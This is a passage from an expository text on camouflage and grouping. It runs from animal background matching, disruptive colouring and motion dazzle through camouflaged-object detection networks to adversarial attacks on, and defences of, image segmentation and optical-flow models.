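In background matching, an animal has the colours and textures of its surroundings, so two separate things look alike. The best pattern depends on the animal's size. Merilaita, Scott-Samuel and Cuthill (2017), in *How camouflage works*, imagine an endless checkerboard. An animal much smaller than a square should be plain black or plain white, but a much larger animal needs squares of its own. Even then, its squares may not line up with those around it, which creates a visible edge. Light from above can also reveal a solid body by making its back brighter than its belly. Many animals have darker backs, which can cancel this difference, and birds attacked artificial caterpillars less often when the caterpillars had this colouring.

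Disruptive colouring makes one body look like several things. A moth might have dark patches that match cracks in the bark and pale patches that match lichen, both running off the edges of its wings. Merilaita and colleagues call this "anti-Gestalt". Viewers group each patch with the part of the background it resembles, and the sharp borders between patches distract them from the true outline. Disruptive colouring can also make separate parts look joined. If a stripe continues from an animal's body onto its folded leg, the leg's outline is harder to see.

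Some disguises, which biologists call masquerade, prevent recognition but not grouping. A stick insect on a bare table is easy to see as one object, but a bird may mistake it for a stick.

### Artificial moths and striped discs

In *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching* (2005), Cuthill, Stevens and colleagues tested disruptive colouring with wild birds as the predators. They made triangular "moths" from waterproof card, printed them with patterns based on real trees, and pinned them to trees with a dead mealworm as the body. They varied the colours, size and location of the patterns and measured how well each pattern worked by the rate at which birds ate the mealworms (University of Bristol, *What the eye doesn't see*, 2005).

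If disruptive colouring breaks up an outline, patterns should work especially well at the edges of the wings, and strong contrast should make them more effective. Cuthill and colleagues compared how long the moth targets survived, using survival analysis, which can include targets still uneaten when observations end. The results supported both predictions, and disruptive patterns protected the targets more than background matching alone would explain.

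However, an uneaten mealworm doesn't show that the bird saw all the patches but failed to group them into a moth. The bird may instead have failed to detect the edge of the wing.

Espinosa and Cuthill (2014), in *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping*, separated these possibilities with people as the predators. Their displays had vertical stripes in two colours. Small squares straddled the borders between stripes and reversed the colours behind them, so each square looked like a striped object on a striped background. People had 15 seconds to say which half of the screen contained a disc slightly lighter than its surroundings. In the critical conditions, the disc had two colours and lay across the border between two stripes, the line down the middle of a square, or the outer edge of a square. The contrast between the disc and its immediate surroundings was the same in all three places,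 but its halves matched what looked like two different objects only at the outer edge.

People chose the wrong half of the screen most often when the disc was at the outer edge. This happened in grey displays, red and green displays, and yellow and blue displays with large squares, but not in yellow and blue displays with small squares. Search times were less consistent. In grey displays with large squares, for example, people took longest to find discs between two stripes. The errors are still good evidence that disruptive colouring can interfere with grouping as well as edge detection, because the disc's edges were equally faint in each case.

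### How much a match is worth when an opponent copies

Camouflage also makes a match weaker evidence for a single object. In the earlier example, patches with colour values of 30 and 31 favoured one object over two by a likelihood ratio of 540, but an opponent can produce the same match on purpose.

Let p₁ be the probability of the evidence if there is one cause, and p₂ its probability if there are two independent causes, so that R = p₁/p₂. Now suppose that in a fraction ε of the scenes with two causes, an opponent copies the joint pattern that one cause would produce. The evidence has probability p₁ in those scenes and p₂ in the others, so its overall probability under two causes is:

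(1 − ε)p₂ + εp₁

The new likelihood ratio is p₁ divided by this sum. Dividing the top and bottom by p₁ gives:

R′ = 1 / ((1 − ε)/R + ε)

This has the same form as the correction for identical cars. However large R becomes, (1 − ε)/R stays above zero, so R′ can never exceed 1/ε. If one in 100 two-cause scenes contains a copy, even the most striking match can't favour a single cause by more than 100 to 1. The table uses ε = 0.01, and its last column gives εR′, the share of two-cause scenes with this evidence that would be copies.

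| Original ratio | Ratio with copying | Share that are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 12 | 11 | 11% |
| 540 | 85 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

The strongest coincidences lose the most value as evidence. Two independent causes produce a match with a ratio of 12 fairly often, so a few copies make little difference. They almost never produce one with a ratio of 540, so the opponent produces most of the two-cause scenes that show such a match. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability of one object drops from 98% to 90% at a ratio of 540 and from 57% to 55% at a ratio of 12.

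The formula assumes perfect copies. A real moth matches the bark less exactly, so a predator that looked closely enough could get stronger evidence than 1/ε.

Disruptive colouring limits how strongly a difference can count against grouping, just as background matching limits how strongly a resemblance can count in favour of it. Suppose that in a fraction δ of the scenes with one cause, the parts look independent. The likelihood ratio then becomes (1 − δ)R + δ, which can't fall below δ. Without disruptive colouring, patches at −3 and 3 in the earlier example are about 1,000 times as likely under two objects as under one. If δ is 0.01, they are only about 91 times as likely.

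Both limits apply jointly to everything the opponent controls. If a moth copies the colour and texture of bark, finding ten more matching patches can't raise the ratio above 1/ε, but a feature the moth can't copy keeps its full value.

### When both sides adapt

The fractions ε and δ change as predators and prey respond to each other. In *Defeating Crypsis* (Troscianko, Lown and colleagues, 2013), people searched for hidden targets on a touch screen over a series of trials. Disruptive patterns concealed targets best, but people also learned to find camouflaged targets faster. A pattern's value to an animal therefore depends on both how well it hides the animal at first and how quickly predators learn to spot it.

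Learning to find one kind of prey can make a predator worse at finding others. Merilaita and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Bond and Kamil in which predators hunting virtual prey concentrated on common types. This gave rare types an advantage and kept the prey varied.

Computer simulations can also replace the predator with a network. In *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023), populations of prey and predators evolve together: the prey evolve camouflage patterns, and the predators learn to find them. Each predator looks at a scene and estimates where the prey is. If the worst estimate misses all the prey, the predator that made it may "starve", and a new one then replaces it. A 2011 version used a human predator. CamoGAN (2020) similarly uses one network to generate patterns and another to try to detect them.

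These systems can test many more patterns than researchers could by pinning them to trees. But the patterns evolve to avoid detection by a particular observer, so a pattern that hides prey from a network may not hide it from a bird.

### When the target moves

Even a moth that matches the bark perfectly stands out when it walks, because the bark doesn't move. Hall and colleagues (2013) measured this effect with people in *Camouflage, detection and identification of moving targets*. They first compared seven kinds of camouflage on still targets and found that background matching and disruptive patterns worked best. When a single target moved across a still background, none of the patterns prevented people from detecting or catching it.

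In another experiment, people had to identify a target among similar moving objects. Camouflage still didn't slow detection or capture, but it did slow identification, and the details of the pattern made little difference. This might help an animal in a herd, because common fate reveals that something is moving, but the viewer still has to pick out the right animal from many similar ones.

People may also be unusually good at detecting a lone moving target. *Background matching can reduce responsiveness of jumping spiders to stimuli in motion* reports that spiders were less likely to detect moving targets that matched the background. The study did not test whether such targets would also escape capture.

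Some animals seem to copy the movement of their surroundings as well as their appearance. *Stealth and deception*, a 2025 study of hunting cuttlefish, gives examples from earlier research. Vine snakes and stick insects sway like vegetation in the wind as they move, although researchers dispute the evidence for this. Hoverflies, dragonflies and falcons can approach their prey along paths that match the image motion produced by the prey's own movement. If a stick insect sways with its branch, common fate groups it with the branch, and the limit of 1/ε applies to motion too.

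#### Motion dazzle

Motion dazzle instead uses bold stripes or zigzags to make a moving target's speed or direction hard to judge, so the target may be easy to see but hard to hit. Navies painted warships this way in both world wars, but *Are Stripes Beneficial?* notes that there is no direct evidence that the paint protected them.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) found that some dazzle patterns distorted people's judgements of speed, most of all at high speeds. They calculated that the effect could make a rocket-propelled grenade miss its aiming point on a Land Rover by about a metre.

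It is less clear that stripes protect a target better than simpler colouring would. In *Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses*, Stevens, Searle and colleagues (2011) had people try to catch moving targets in a computer game. People caught striped targets less often than white or background-matching ones, but they caught plain grey targets no more often than striped ones. *The role of stripe orientation in target capture success* describes support for the dazzle hypothesis as mixed for this reason. Grey targets with the same average brightness as the background may be hard to follow. Dazzle is also weak evidence about grouping, because a viewer who misjudges an object's speed has already separated it from its surroundings.

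### Networks that search for camouflaged animals

In camouflaged-object detection, a network receives a photograph and must produce a mask for the hidden object, usually an animal. Most of these networks learn from masks that people have drawn. COD10K is a standard set with 2,026 test photographs. The network BiRefNet scores 0.913 out of 1 on it by the S-measure, which rates how well a mask's structure matches the true one.

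*UCOD-DPL* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector without hand-drawn masks. It compares DINO's patch features to separate the likely background from everything else, which gives a rough starting mask. A student network learns from these masks and, increasingly, from the predictions of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The system also enlarges small objects and segments them again.

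| Method | Learned from drawn masks? | S-measure on COD10K |
|---|---|---|
| BiRefNet | Yes | 0.913 |
| UCOD-DPL with DINOv2 | No | 0.834 |
| UCOD-DPL with the original DINO | No | 0.727 |
| UCOD-DPL with DINOv2, random starting masks | No | 0.667 |
| TokenCut | No | 0.658 |
| UCOD-DPL with DINOv2, blank starting masks | No | 0.459 |

TokenCut, an older method that divides an image's features into two groups, scored 0.658, which is unimpressive compared with the controls. A network that learned from random blobs scored slightly higher. Another learned from blank masks and so never produced a valid mask, but it still scored 0.459.

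Changing the encoder from DINO to DINOv2 raised the score by 0.107. For camouflage too, then, much of the grouping depends on the pretrained features, which can separate an animal from its background even when the two look alike to a casual viewer.

#### Detectors that always find something

Yan and colleagues' system learned without labels, but its 4,040 training photographs came from collections assembled for this task, so it didn't have to determine whether something was hidden in the picture. Most detectors trained on masks have the same advantage.

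*Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent detectors, RUN and CamoDiffusion, on pictures with no camouflaged object. Both reported one in about 95% of 1,000 pictures of empty backgrounds and in all 2,000 pictures of objects that weren't camouflaged. The second result is less surprising, because the detectors hadn't been trained to distinguish hidden objects from obvious ones.

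In terms of Bayes' rule, these detectors had learned a prior probability of 1 that a picture contains a hidden animal. If every training picture contains one, the network only has to find the most likely place for it, and no evidence can lower that probability. Chen and colleagues retrained the detectors with empty backgrounds and ordinary objects included, and gave them separate outputs for the three kinds of picture. False alarms fell to about 8% on empty backgrounds, and on ordinary objects they fell to 22% for RUN and 18% for CamoDiffusion. Chen and colleagues' own network, which first decides whether there is an object and then whether it is camouflaged, still had false alarms on 5% of backgrounds and 18% of ordinary objects.

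Spiders and insects are common in camouflage datasets, so a detector could learn to look for spiders instead of camouflage. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues chose ordinary pictures with a similar mix of animals.

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, have similar problems. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Discover, Segment, and Select*, report that relying on such models alone often leads to wrong locations, missed objects and false alarms. Their method, which needs no further training, proposes objects by grouping visual features, refines the proposals with the segmentation model SAM, and then uses a language model to choose the best mask. It did better than earlier methods of this kind on several benchmarks, especially when a picture contained more than one hidden object.

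#### Does video help?

Since movement gives camouflaged animals away to people, we would expect detectors to do much better with video. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CAMotion* on 474 videos of 151 kinds of animal, almost all of which move or change pose. They also used MoCA-Mask, an older, smaller set whose test animals are mostly tiny. The table gives the average overlap with the true masks for four of the 20 methods they tested.

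| Method | Input | CAMotion | MoCA-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGINet | Single frames | 0.551 | 0.357 |
| ZoomNeXt | Video | 0.523 | 0.422 |
| EMIP | Video and optical flow | 0.506 | 0.292 |
| SAM 2, without a prompt | Video | 0.003 | 0.035 |

The best method on CAMotion processes one frame at a time. Using video helped more on MoCA-Mask, perhaps because a tiny animal has little visible texture to recognise. SAM 2 normally tracks an object that someone has marked in the first frame, and without that mark it found almost nothing.

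These methods differ in many ways besides their use of motion. ZoomNeXt allows a closer comparison because it has both an image version and a video version. When trained on CAMotion, the image version scored 0.774 on the S-measure and the video version scored 0.779. The image version scored 0.836 when trained on COD10K's still photographs instead. For this detector, the choice of training images affected the score much more than access to motion did.

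The videos contain useful motion. In Yao and colleagues' examples, optical flow partly reveals a clownfish and a willow warbler, but it helps little when the camera turns or the animal barely moves. A video detector that mistakes a leaf for an animal in one frame may also keep following the leaf in later frames. ZoomNeXt's overlap fell from 0.591 on short videos to 0.430 on long ones. The methods also received only every fifth frame, which makes movement harder to measure. The results therefore show that current detectors use motion poorly, much as flow networks did with random dots, not that motion is a poor cue.

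*ZS-VCOS* (2025) uses optical flow more directly, combining it with a detector that finds objects from verbal descriptions. Without training on camouflage videos, it found a stick insect and a snow leopard that ZoomNeXt missed completely, but it struggled with a pygmy seahorse. On another version of the older dataset, its detection success rate was 0.697, compared with 0.645 for FlowSAM, which learned from labelled videos of ordinary objects.

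None of these systems had to discover what an object is from camouflaged scenes alone. Detectors trained on masks were given the outlines of thousands of hidden animals, and *ZS-VCOS* uses an object detector already trained on named things. Motion Grouping, which learned to segment ordinary videos without labels, is closer to unaided discovery. Its detection success rate on the same videos was 0.484. It is also an older method, so the lack of labels may not explain the whole gap.

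## Adversarial images and networks that group

An adversarial image is an image altered on purpose to make a neural network err. Someone who has a copy of the network can make one by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error and adjusting the pixels to increase it. This is much faster than the evolution of a moth's pattern, which takes many generations of exposure to birds.

Researchers limit the alteration because an attacker could otherwise replace the picture. The most common rule limits the change to each colour value, which usually runs from 0 to 255. Many studies allow a change of at most 8 levels, written as 8/255, which people rarely notice. Other rules limit the total change across the image, or allow any change inside a small patch.

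Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up. Suppose a network sums the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 image, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. If each value randomly rises or falls by 8/255, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 12. If an attacker instead raises every value with a weight of +1 and lowers every value with a weight of −1 by the same amount, the total rises by about 4,700. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can exploit them in a similar way.

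### Three ways to spoil a grouping

In the earlier example of the brown dog on the lawn, an opponent could paint the dog green, so that two separate things look alike, or paint half of it white, so that one thing looks varied. The opponent could also leave the dog alone and change every pixel of the photograph slightly, so that people see no difference but a network groups the dog with the lawn.

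Green paint is background matching, which gives one uniform area two causes, while white paint is disruptive colouring, which makes one thing look like several. Both kinds of camouflage can also fool people, and both directly violate the common-cause assumption, so the limits on how much evidence a match or a difference can provide apply to them.

A change too small to see barely alters the visible differences between objects. Suppose the dog has an average brightness of 90 and the lawn 150. If no pixel's brightness can change by more than 8, the averages still differ by at least 44, and a system that compared them would still separate the dog from the lawn. A network that merges the two after such a change is probably using cues that people don't see, though it might instead be calculating the same visible difference in an unstable way.

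The distinction also depends on contrast. If a moth is only 10 levels darker than the bark, changing each by up to 8 levels could remove the difference, so even a very small alteration could work as ordinary camouflage.

### Segmentation networks

Semantic segmentation networks give every pixel a category, such as dog or grass. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 trained segmentation models and found that attacks with a limit of 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely. It also cites earlier results for PSPNet, a widely used network, whose mean overlap with the true regions fell from 76.9% to 0.13% under attack. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), a newer attack with the same limit brought the mean overlap below 3% within ten rounds of adjustments.

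Robustness to ordinary image faults does not reliably predict robustness to adversarial attacks. Across the models in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, performance on images with noise, blur or fog did not correlate strongly with performance under attack.

These scores depend on the category labels as well as the grouping. If an attack changed the category of every dog pixel from "dog" to "cat", the overlap for dogs would be zero even though the outline was still perfect. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) would still be 1 because it ignores the names of groups. A near-zero overlap therefore shows that the categories are wrong, but not how much the grouping has changed.

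### Segment Anything

The original Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces masks without categories, so attacks on it come closer to testing grouping than attacks on models that also assign categories. A user marks an object with a point or a box, and SAM outlines it. SAM 2 stores that mark and features from recent frames so that it can follow the object through a video.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that this design made older attacks less effective. With perturbations limited to 10/255, an attack called DarkSAM lowered SAM's performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. Altering a single frame mid-video did little harm, but disrupting the features stored from earlier frames did noticeable damage. They also suggest that SAM 2's more varied training data may have helped it resist the attacks.

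They then designed an attack that also targeted the memory. The attack makes the features of successive frames less alike and pushes the network to treat the object as background. On video, it left an average overlap of 34% to 49% across three versions of SAM 2 and different types of prompt. The memory had protected SAM 2 partly because earlier attacks had not targeted it.

SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase, such as "brown dog", and segments everything that fits it. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked it by adding the same pattern to every frame of every video, again with a limit of 10/255. They developed the pattern on one dataset, SA-CO, and also tested it on others. The table shows the mean overlap, in percent, before and after the attack.

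| Prompt | Dataset | Video | Single frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SA-CO | 68.5 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 0.1 |
| Point | YouTube | 85.3 → 6.3 | 74.2 → 0.1 |
| Box | YouTube | 88.3 → 39.6 | 88.2 → 4.2 |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.1 → 41.1 | 88.0 → 4.0 |

The zero score for text prompts is weak evidence about grouping. Before SAM 3 outlines anything, a detector estimates whether the named object is present, and the attack works partly by lowering that estimate. SAM 3 may have failed to detect the dog rather than grouped it with the lawn. Box prompts, which give the network the object's location, were the most resistant to the attack, but it still cut their overlap by more than half on video and almost to zero on single frames.

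### Optical flow

Attacks can also disrupt motion estimates. Anurag Ranjan and colleagues showed in *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) that a patch covering less than 1% of an image could cause large errors in some flow networks, extending far beyond the patch. Networks that first estimate motion at a coarse scale and then refine it were less affected.

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2022), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the patches' effect to the ambiguity of motion seen through a small window and to poor design choices in some networks. Correcting those choices made the networks robust to patches. Schrodi and colleagues also found that an attacker with access to both the network and the particular video could push the estimated flow towards almost any result, but a single pattern used for all videos had little effect.

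An attacker who made the dog's estimated motion match the lawn's could therefore defeat any system that groups by common fate.

### Slot models and same-object signals

No published attack seems to directly target the way slot models group things. It is less clear whether anyone has attacked the same-object signals in vision transformers. Some studies test slot models on difficult images. Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colours and sizes of objects, and Singh and colleagues used a benchmark of "natural adversarial" photographs, which are hard but unaltered, but neither study tailored its images to defeat a particular network.

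A direct attack would look for a small change to an image that lowers a slot model's ARI, or that makes a probe link patches on two different dogs. The change should leave the network able to recognise dogs, so that a failure of recognition couldn't explain the result. Slot models that use a pretrained encoder may well be vulnerable, because an attack can alter the encoder's features before the model divides them into slots.

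The closest evidence comes from a network that groups without slots. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built AKOrN, whose units behave like rotating clock hands that pull on each other. In the simplest version of the underlying model, each unit's angle θ changes at this rate:

rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + sum of Jᵢⱼ × sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) over all other units j

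Here ωᵢ is the unit's own speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit j. Positive connections draw units towards the same direction. Suppose ten units point in the same direction and are all connected with strength 1, and an attack turns one of them by 40 degrees. Each of the other nine pulls it back by sin 40°, or 0.64, for a total of 5.8. But if the attack turns all ten by 40 degrees, they still point in the same direction, so their connections don't pull them back.

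In AKOrN, the features of one object tend to synchronise, so clustering the features divides the image into objects. On the textured scenes of ClevrTex, AKOrN reached an ARI of 88.5%, compared with 62.4% for the original slot attention. On the ClevrTex camouflage set, AKOrN scored 77.0% and slot attention 57.5%.

Miyato and colleagues also attacked AKOrN with a limit of 8/255, but they measured how well it classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 58.9%, while that of two ordinary networks fell to zero. The most robust version of AKOrN used only convolutions, whereas the version that was best at finding objects used attention. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AKOrN's groups survive an attack.

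In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy under attack to 76.6% by adding a stage of training without labels. But when they gave each unit four dimensions instead of two, accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.8% to 92.1%. Units can still synchronise in four dimensions, so synchrony alone can't explain the robustness.

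### Predictive but fragile features

Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues gave an influential explanation of these attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that networks learn some patterns that predict the right answer but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image.

For a task with two categories, let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in image x, with its average set to zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y:

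average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change, δ, to each image:

average of y × f(x + δ) > 0

A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a faint texture that raises or lowers brightness by 2 levels might predict the category well, but a change of 8 levels could easily reverse the texture.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs until a network assigned them to randomly chosen categories, then relabelled them to match. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person; a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried useful information about the categories.

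The journal *Distill* published several replies. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features could have leaked into the altered images and accounted for part of the result. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, so the new network may partly have been copying the old one. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images whose alterations carried no useful information about the categories, so some attacks do exploit only flaws in the network. The replies are consistent with a more modest conclusion, that fragile but predictive features explain some adversarial images and not others.

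The same could be true of learned grouping. Suppose the dog's fur has a grain too faint for people to see. The grain matches on both sides of a fence slat because one dog produced it, so a network that uses it is relying on a real common cause. But an attacker can copy or erase the grain without changing anything visible. Other faint cues, such as the traces that image compression leaves along edges, may help predict an object's outline without coming from the object. A successful attack doesn't reveal which kind of cue the network used, so it can't show that the network ignores common causes.

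One could adapt Ilyas and colleagues' experiment to test whether adversarial alterations contain real grouping cues. Researchers would invisibly alter photographs until a network grouped their parts wrongly, then train a new network on the altered photographs to reproduce the wrong groupings. If this network then grouped the parts of unaltered photographs correctly, the alterations must have contained real cues.

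### Photographs that confuse people

People make grouping errors too. *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a forum post, compares optical illusions to adversarial images, arguing that both exploit assumptions that usually work. A commenter objects that an attacker can push a network towards almost any wrong answer, whereas each illusion produces a specific, easily interpreted error.

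Dayanandan, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Thinking and Logical Processing*, compared human and network errors. They collected 1,000 unaltered photographs in which position, shading or pose happens to suggest the wrong grouping. In one, shading makes a hand match the shirt next to it, and the two form a smooth curve. On average, the 100 participants found 96% of the images confusing, and they recognised the confusion immediately in about half.

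For each image, the researchers drew one mask for the correct grouping and another for the mistake people tend to make, then checked which mask a network's output matched. The table gives the results for Swin-S, one of the most accurate segmentation networks they tested.

| Source of confusion | Correct | Same mistake as people |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 30% | 46% |
| Proximity | 28% | 45% |
| Figure and ground | 40% | 41% |
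| Separate parts that seem to continue behind something | 66% | 27% |
| Parts of mismatched size | 13% | 74% |

Swin-S was more likely to make the human mistake than to be correct when nearby or similar things were misleading. This suggests that segmentation networks use some of the same visible cues as people, in addition to any fragile ones. Parts of mismatched size were the hardest for the networks. People can often correct their first impression by noticing, for instance, that a head is too small for the body below it, but the networks did not seem to make this correction.

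The agreement is less striking because the photographs were a biased sample. The collectors searched for images that confuse people, and the mistake people make may be the most obvious one. The study also included no photographs chosen for confusing networks but not people. Multimodal language models from 2024 did much better on most kinds of confusion, but they only had to answer yes-or-no or counting questions, which are easier than drawing a mask.

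### Defences

Adversarial training is the standard defence. It adds altered images to the training set along with the correct answers, which makes fragile cues less useful but supplies no new ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* collects results from attackers who had full access to the defended networks. Training helped a great deal, but scores were still much lower under attack than on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained PSPNet scored 76.0% on unaltered images and 23.0% under attack, while the undefended version scored 0.13% under attack. A newer network with a different design scored 75.2% on unaltered images and 34.6% under a stronger combination of attacks.

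Adversarial training may also bring a network's cues closer to those people use. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks seem to use features that people can understand more easily. The same training could encourage a grouping network to rely on visible colour, texture and shape, but the network would still be vulnerable to camouflage such as green paint.

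Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, adjusted only 512 of SAM's roughly 94 million parameters. This improved its mean overlap under various attacks by at least 15%. Testing the adjusted model on images tailored to attack it, rather than the original, would show how much of the gain lasts.

Defences often look stronger than they are until someone tests them with a well-designed attack. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, a network called Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than others. But when an attack limited to only 2/255 ran for twice as many rounds of adjustment, Mask2Former's overlap fell to 0.35%, below a rival's 3.8%. Its design had only made the attack harder to carry out. Habibi and colleagues designed their main test to account for their network's use of randomness, but images made to fool a different network still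 lowered their network's accuracy to 70.6%, so 76.6% is not its worst case.

Motion adds a cue that painted camouflage can't easily copy, since a green dog still moves differently from the lawn. It offers much less protection against someone who can alter the video file, because the same pixels determine both the appearance and the estimated motion. SAM 2's memory illustrates the difficulty, although it isn't a test of common fate. It resisted attacks designed for single images but not one designed specifically for it. The single pattern used against SAM 3 stays fixed in the frame while objects move, so a defence could look for such a pattern. An attacker who knew this could make the pattern move too.

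Depth helps most when it comes from a separate sensor. If a network estimates depth from the altered photograph, the attacker may be able to change the estimate too. A laser scanner measures distance without using the photograph, but attackers can target the camera and the scanner at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang and colleagues designed solid objects that driving systems using both sensors failed to detect. They tested detection rather than grouping.

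Several views make physical camouflage harder, because a pattern that matches the background from one side may not match it from another. They help less if the attacker can alter every image. An explicit scene model could also reject implausible objects, such as a person with three legs or a car with too many wheels, but it would still depend on its measurements. For example, GenMatter, which infers moving objects as hidden causes, uses a flow network for some videos, so an attack on the flow could cause errors even if its inference about causes were sound. No published work seems to have tested grouping with either defence against an attacker who knew about it.
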